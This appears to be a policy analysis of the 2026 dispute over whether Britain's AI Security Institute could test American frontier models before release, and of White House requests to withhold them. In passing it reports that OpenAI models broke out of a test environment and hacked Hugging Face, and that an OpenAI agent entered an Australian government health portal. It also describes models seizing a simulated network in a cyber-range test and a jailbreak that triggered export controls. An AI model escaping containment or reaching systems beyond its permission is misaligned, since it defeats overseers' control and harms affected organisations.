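Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the American center's May testing agreements as a sharp change from the earlier policy of rapid innovation without guardrails. Anthropic and OpenAI had also accepted updated versions of their 2024 agreements. In June President Trump signed an executive order that ruled out a licensing regime but promised a "voluntary process" in which companies would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reported that, later that month, OpenAI executives said the process did not exist yet.

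The government acted without it in June, using export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials imposed the controls after discovering a jailbreak, and Anthropic withdrew its most advanced models worldwide for several weeks, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting. The European Commission warned at the time that security was a shared problem and that the measures should not discriminate against partners.

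Britain asked for an exemption, but City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cited a source who told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of special treatment. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that the British institute was one of "only a handful of organisations" to have had both models before their release. The June controls therefore stopped people in Britain from using finished models, while in September the institute lost the chance to test one before release.

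In June the National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science and technology office also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relied on one unnamed source, called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. By August the government was approving the lists of organisations that could use the most powerful models from Anthropic and OpenAI, two people told CNBC. The White House called participation "voluntary", according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

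### Mythos 5.1 and the reported request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners in Project Glasswing, its access programme for Mythos models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted Anthropic's announcement, which said that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to widen access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that Anthropic had left the British institute out of pre-release testing for the first time. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it that same week.

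The first reports, on 9 September, treated the decision as Anthropic's own. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, wrote that the company had "declined to submit" its model. But a British government source told the Financial Times that national security officials feared the start of a trend. Some officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, though nobody had confirmed this. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government's work, had already ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to new models.

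Ed Davey, leader of the Liberal Democrats, raised the report in the House of Commons the same day. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep people safer, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business and trade committee, that Anthropic had made clear when it launched Mythos 5.1 that "no organisations outside of the US" had the model. In the letter, which ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes, he also stressed that his institute had tested GPT-6 Astra. If he was right about Anthropic, the network's other members outside the United States did not have Mythos 5.1 either.

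Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers. Its sources were an unnamed senior administration official and an unnamed person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Asked for the reason, the administration official said "Because they're American companies" and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and the White House did not reply to either.

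Later accounts simplified the order of events. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that the request had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, but the model came out more than three weeks before anyone reported the request. The account can still be right if the White House had asked privately by the end of August. The official's remark about a standing policy and Anthropic's reference to coordinating with the government both support that possibility. Anthropic has not said why it excluded the institute, so a link to the request is probable but unproven.

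### What the White House wanted

Politico reported that the companies could give Britain their models once the American government had reviewed them. Bloomberg's wording was similar in September and slightly stricter in October, when it wrote that companies had to wait until American authorities "deemed them secure". The Telegraph reported that companies should not share new models with the institute "before release", according to a Reuters story in The Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

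The difference matters because the institute tries to find weaknesses while a developer can still fix them. Under Politico's version, the British would test after the Americans but possibly before the public launch, while under the Telegraph's they would have no early access. In practice, the two could have much the same effect. If a company gave Washington a model 30 days before release, as the June order envisaged, and the American review took most of that time, the British would have only a few days left.

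Politico's version has better support because the official who explained the policy described it that way. It also fits better with the test of GPT-6 Astra. A ban on all sharing before release would have prevented that test if already in force, but a rule that American officials go first would not have.

The purpose of the review is also uncertain. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, which suggests first using a new model to find and repair weaknesses in American computers. *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg story in Business Standard, reports that the aim was to check that the models themselves were secure. Either aim would justify a delay, but neither explains why a long-standing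 testing partner could not work alongside the Americans.

### The reversal in October

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. According to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), the institute would again get unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

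Narayan confirmed the access in a speech in London the next day, but avoided saying that Britain had lost it. He spoke of working with the American government "to retain access", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. He named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. It is therefore unclear whether the institute has since received Mythos 5.1.

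When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was still "very confident" that the institute could test the latest generation of models, but he did not announce any new agreement that would prevent another interruption.

| Claim | On the record | Other reports |
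|---|---|---|
| Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute | Anthropic's announcement; de Zoete's letter | Financial Times |
| The White House asked companies to hold models back | No public confirmation from the White House | Two unnamed sources in Politico; an unnamed British official in Bloomberg |
| Anthropic acted on that request | Anthropic said only that it was "coordinating" with the government | Suspicions of unnamed British officials |
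| The White House withdrew the request | Narayan announced access but not how Britain had got it back | The Telegraph |

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. The interruption was much longer for Anthropic's newest model, Mythos 5.1, which launched nearly six weeks before Narayan's speech.

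### The coordinator's dependence on American companies

The institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Parliament would have to legislate to change that. Such a law might not have helped much in September, since the companies would have had to choose between a British demand and a White House request. In July, before the dispute, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, wrote that a few American and Chinese companies dominate advanced AI development, and that it was unclear on what terms Britain would have access.

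The network's mission statement does not cover access to companies' models, so Britain had no network commitment to appeal to. Britain's 2024 agreement with the American institute does cover access, but it evidently did not stop a White House office from intervening.

The dispute also affected other members, because Britain is the only member besides the United States known to test leading American models regularly before release. If its access lapsed, every other member would depend on what the American government and the companies chose to publish, and the American center was reportedly ordered in June to stop publishing its assessments.

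The network's joint work was less at risk. Its joint tests had mostly used open models, and its July 2026 guide covers testing methods. Members could have continued both kinds of work without access to Mythos 5.1, but they would have known less about how well their methods worked on the most capable systems.

No member or meeting of the network appears to have helped end the dispute. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, while Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Officials may have used contacts made through the network without saying so. But the network's American member, the center in the Commerce Department, does not appear in accounts of the request or the reversal. The decision lay with White House officials who do not represent the United States in the network.

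### The 2025 mandate and the incidents of summer 2026

Howard Lutnick's 2025 mandate for the American center is a weak explanation for the request. He told the center to guard against burdensome foreign regulation, but the British institute is not a regulator, and he said nothing about limiting allies' tests. His instructions also did not bind the National Cyber Director's office, which made the request. The mandate and the request do have a similar outlook, since "because they're American companies" is a claim about national ownership, which fits Lutnick's emphasis on American dominance.

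The security incidents of summer 2026 are a better explanation, and Reuters linked the request to them. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 23 September Australian officials revealed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health data portal in June.

But the dates limit how much these incidents can explain. The export controls on Anthropic and the request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 both came in June, before the Hugging Face attack. The Australian disclosure came three weeks after the launch of Mythos 5.1, although American officials may have known of the breach earlier. The incidents probably made the White House more cautious, but it had already begun deciding who could use new models.

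Models' growing ability to carry out cyberattacks is the explanation that best fits the dates. An administration that had kept the institute's original name would have had the same reason to examine such models first. It might have been more willing to let Britain test them at the same time, as happened in 2024, but nobody can know that.

In 2026 the White House cited security as its reason for making Britain, an ally, wait for access to American models. Britain had already put "security" in its institute's name, but the change did not prevent the delay.

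### Events since October

Britain has since become more closely tied to the same companies. In late October it announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect biological threats and speed up vaccine development. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, the government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them in computing, model credits, technical support and access to their models. Another American restriction could therefore disrupt British research as well as British testing.

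Access to OpenAI's models has worked in practice. On 1 December the institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. Both models gained control of the company's research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

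The test is weaker evidence about attacks on real companies, because no security team was watching the network and a faulty router setting gave the models an easier start than the institute had intended. It does provide some evidence about access. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reported that OpenAI had confirmed the institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The testers also worked with the safeguards disabled, which presumably required OpenAI's cooperation.

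Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access. They suggest that it help British companies become trusted testers and study how to verify AI systems and trace what AI agents do. They also want the institute's Inspect software, which several other national institutes use, to become the industry standard. Britain could do much of this as Network Coordinator without anyone's permission, but it would need American cooperation to test such methods on the newest closed models.

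At the United Nations in September, Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles on frontier AI, and said this would be the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. China, whose companies make the leading models outside the United States, belongs to the G20 but not to the network. If the G20 governments agreed on principles, they would need common tests to apply them. The network's guidance could provide a starting point, though ministers have not publicly proposed using it.

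Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme" that same week, and Britain needs his government's goodwill both for access to models and for any G20 agreement. Butcher expected the two governments to clash over regulation as soon as access resumed. The British had another chance to seek support at an AI safety summit called by King Charles, which was due to take place at Buckingham Palace on 4 December.
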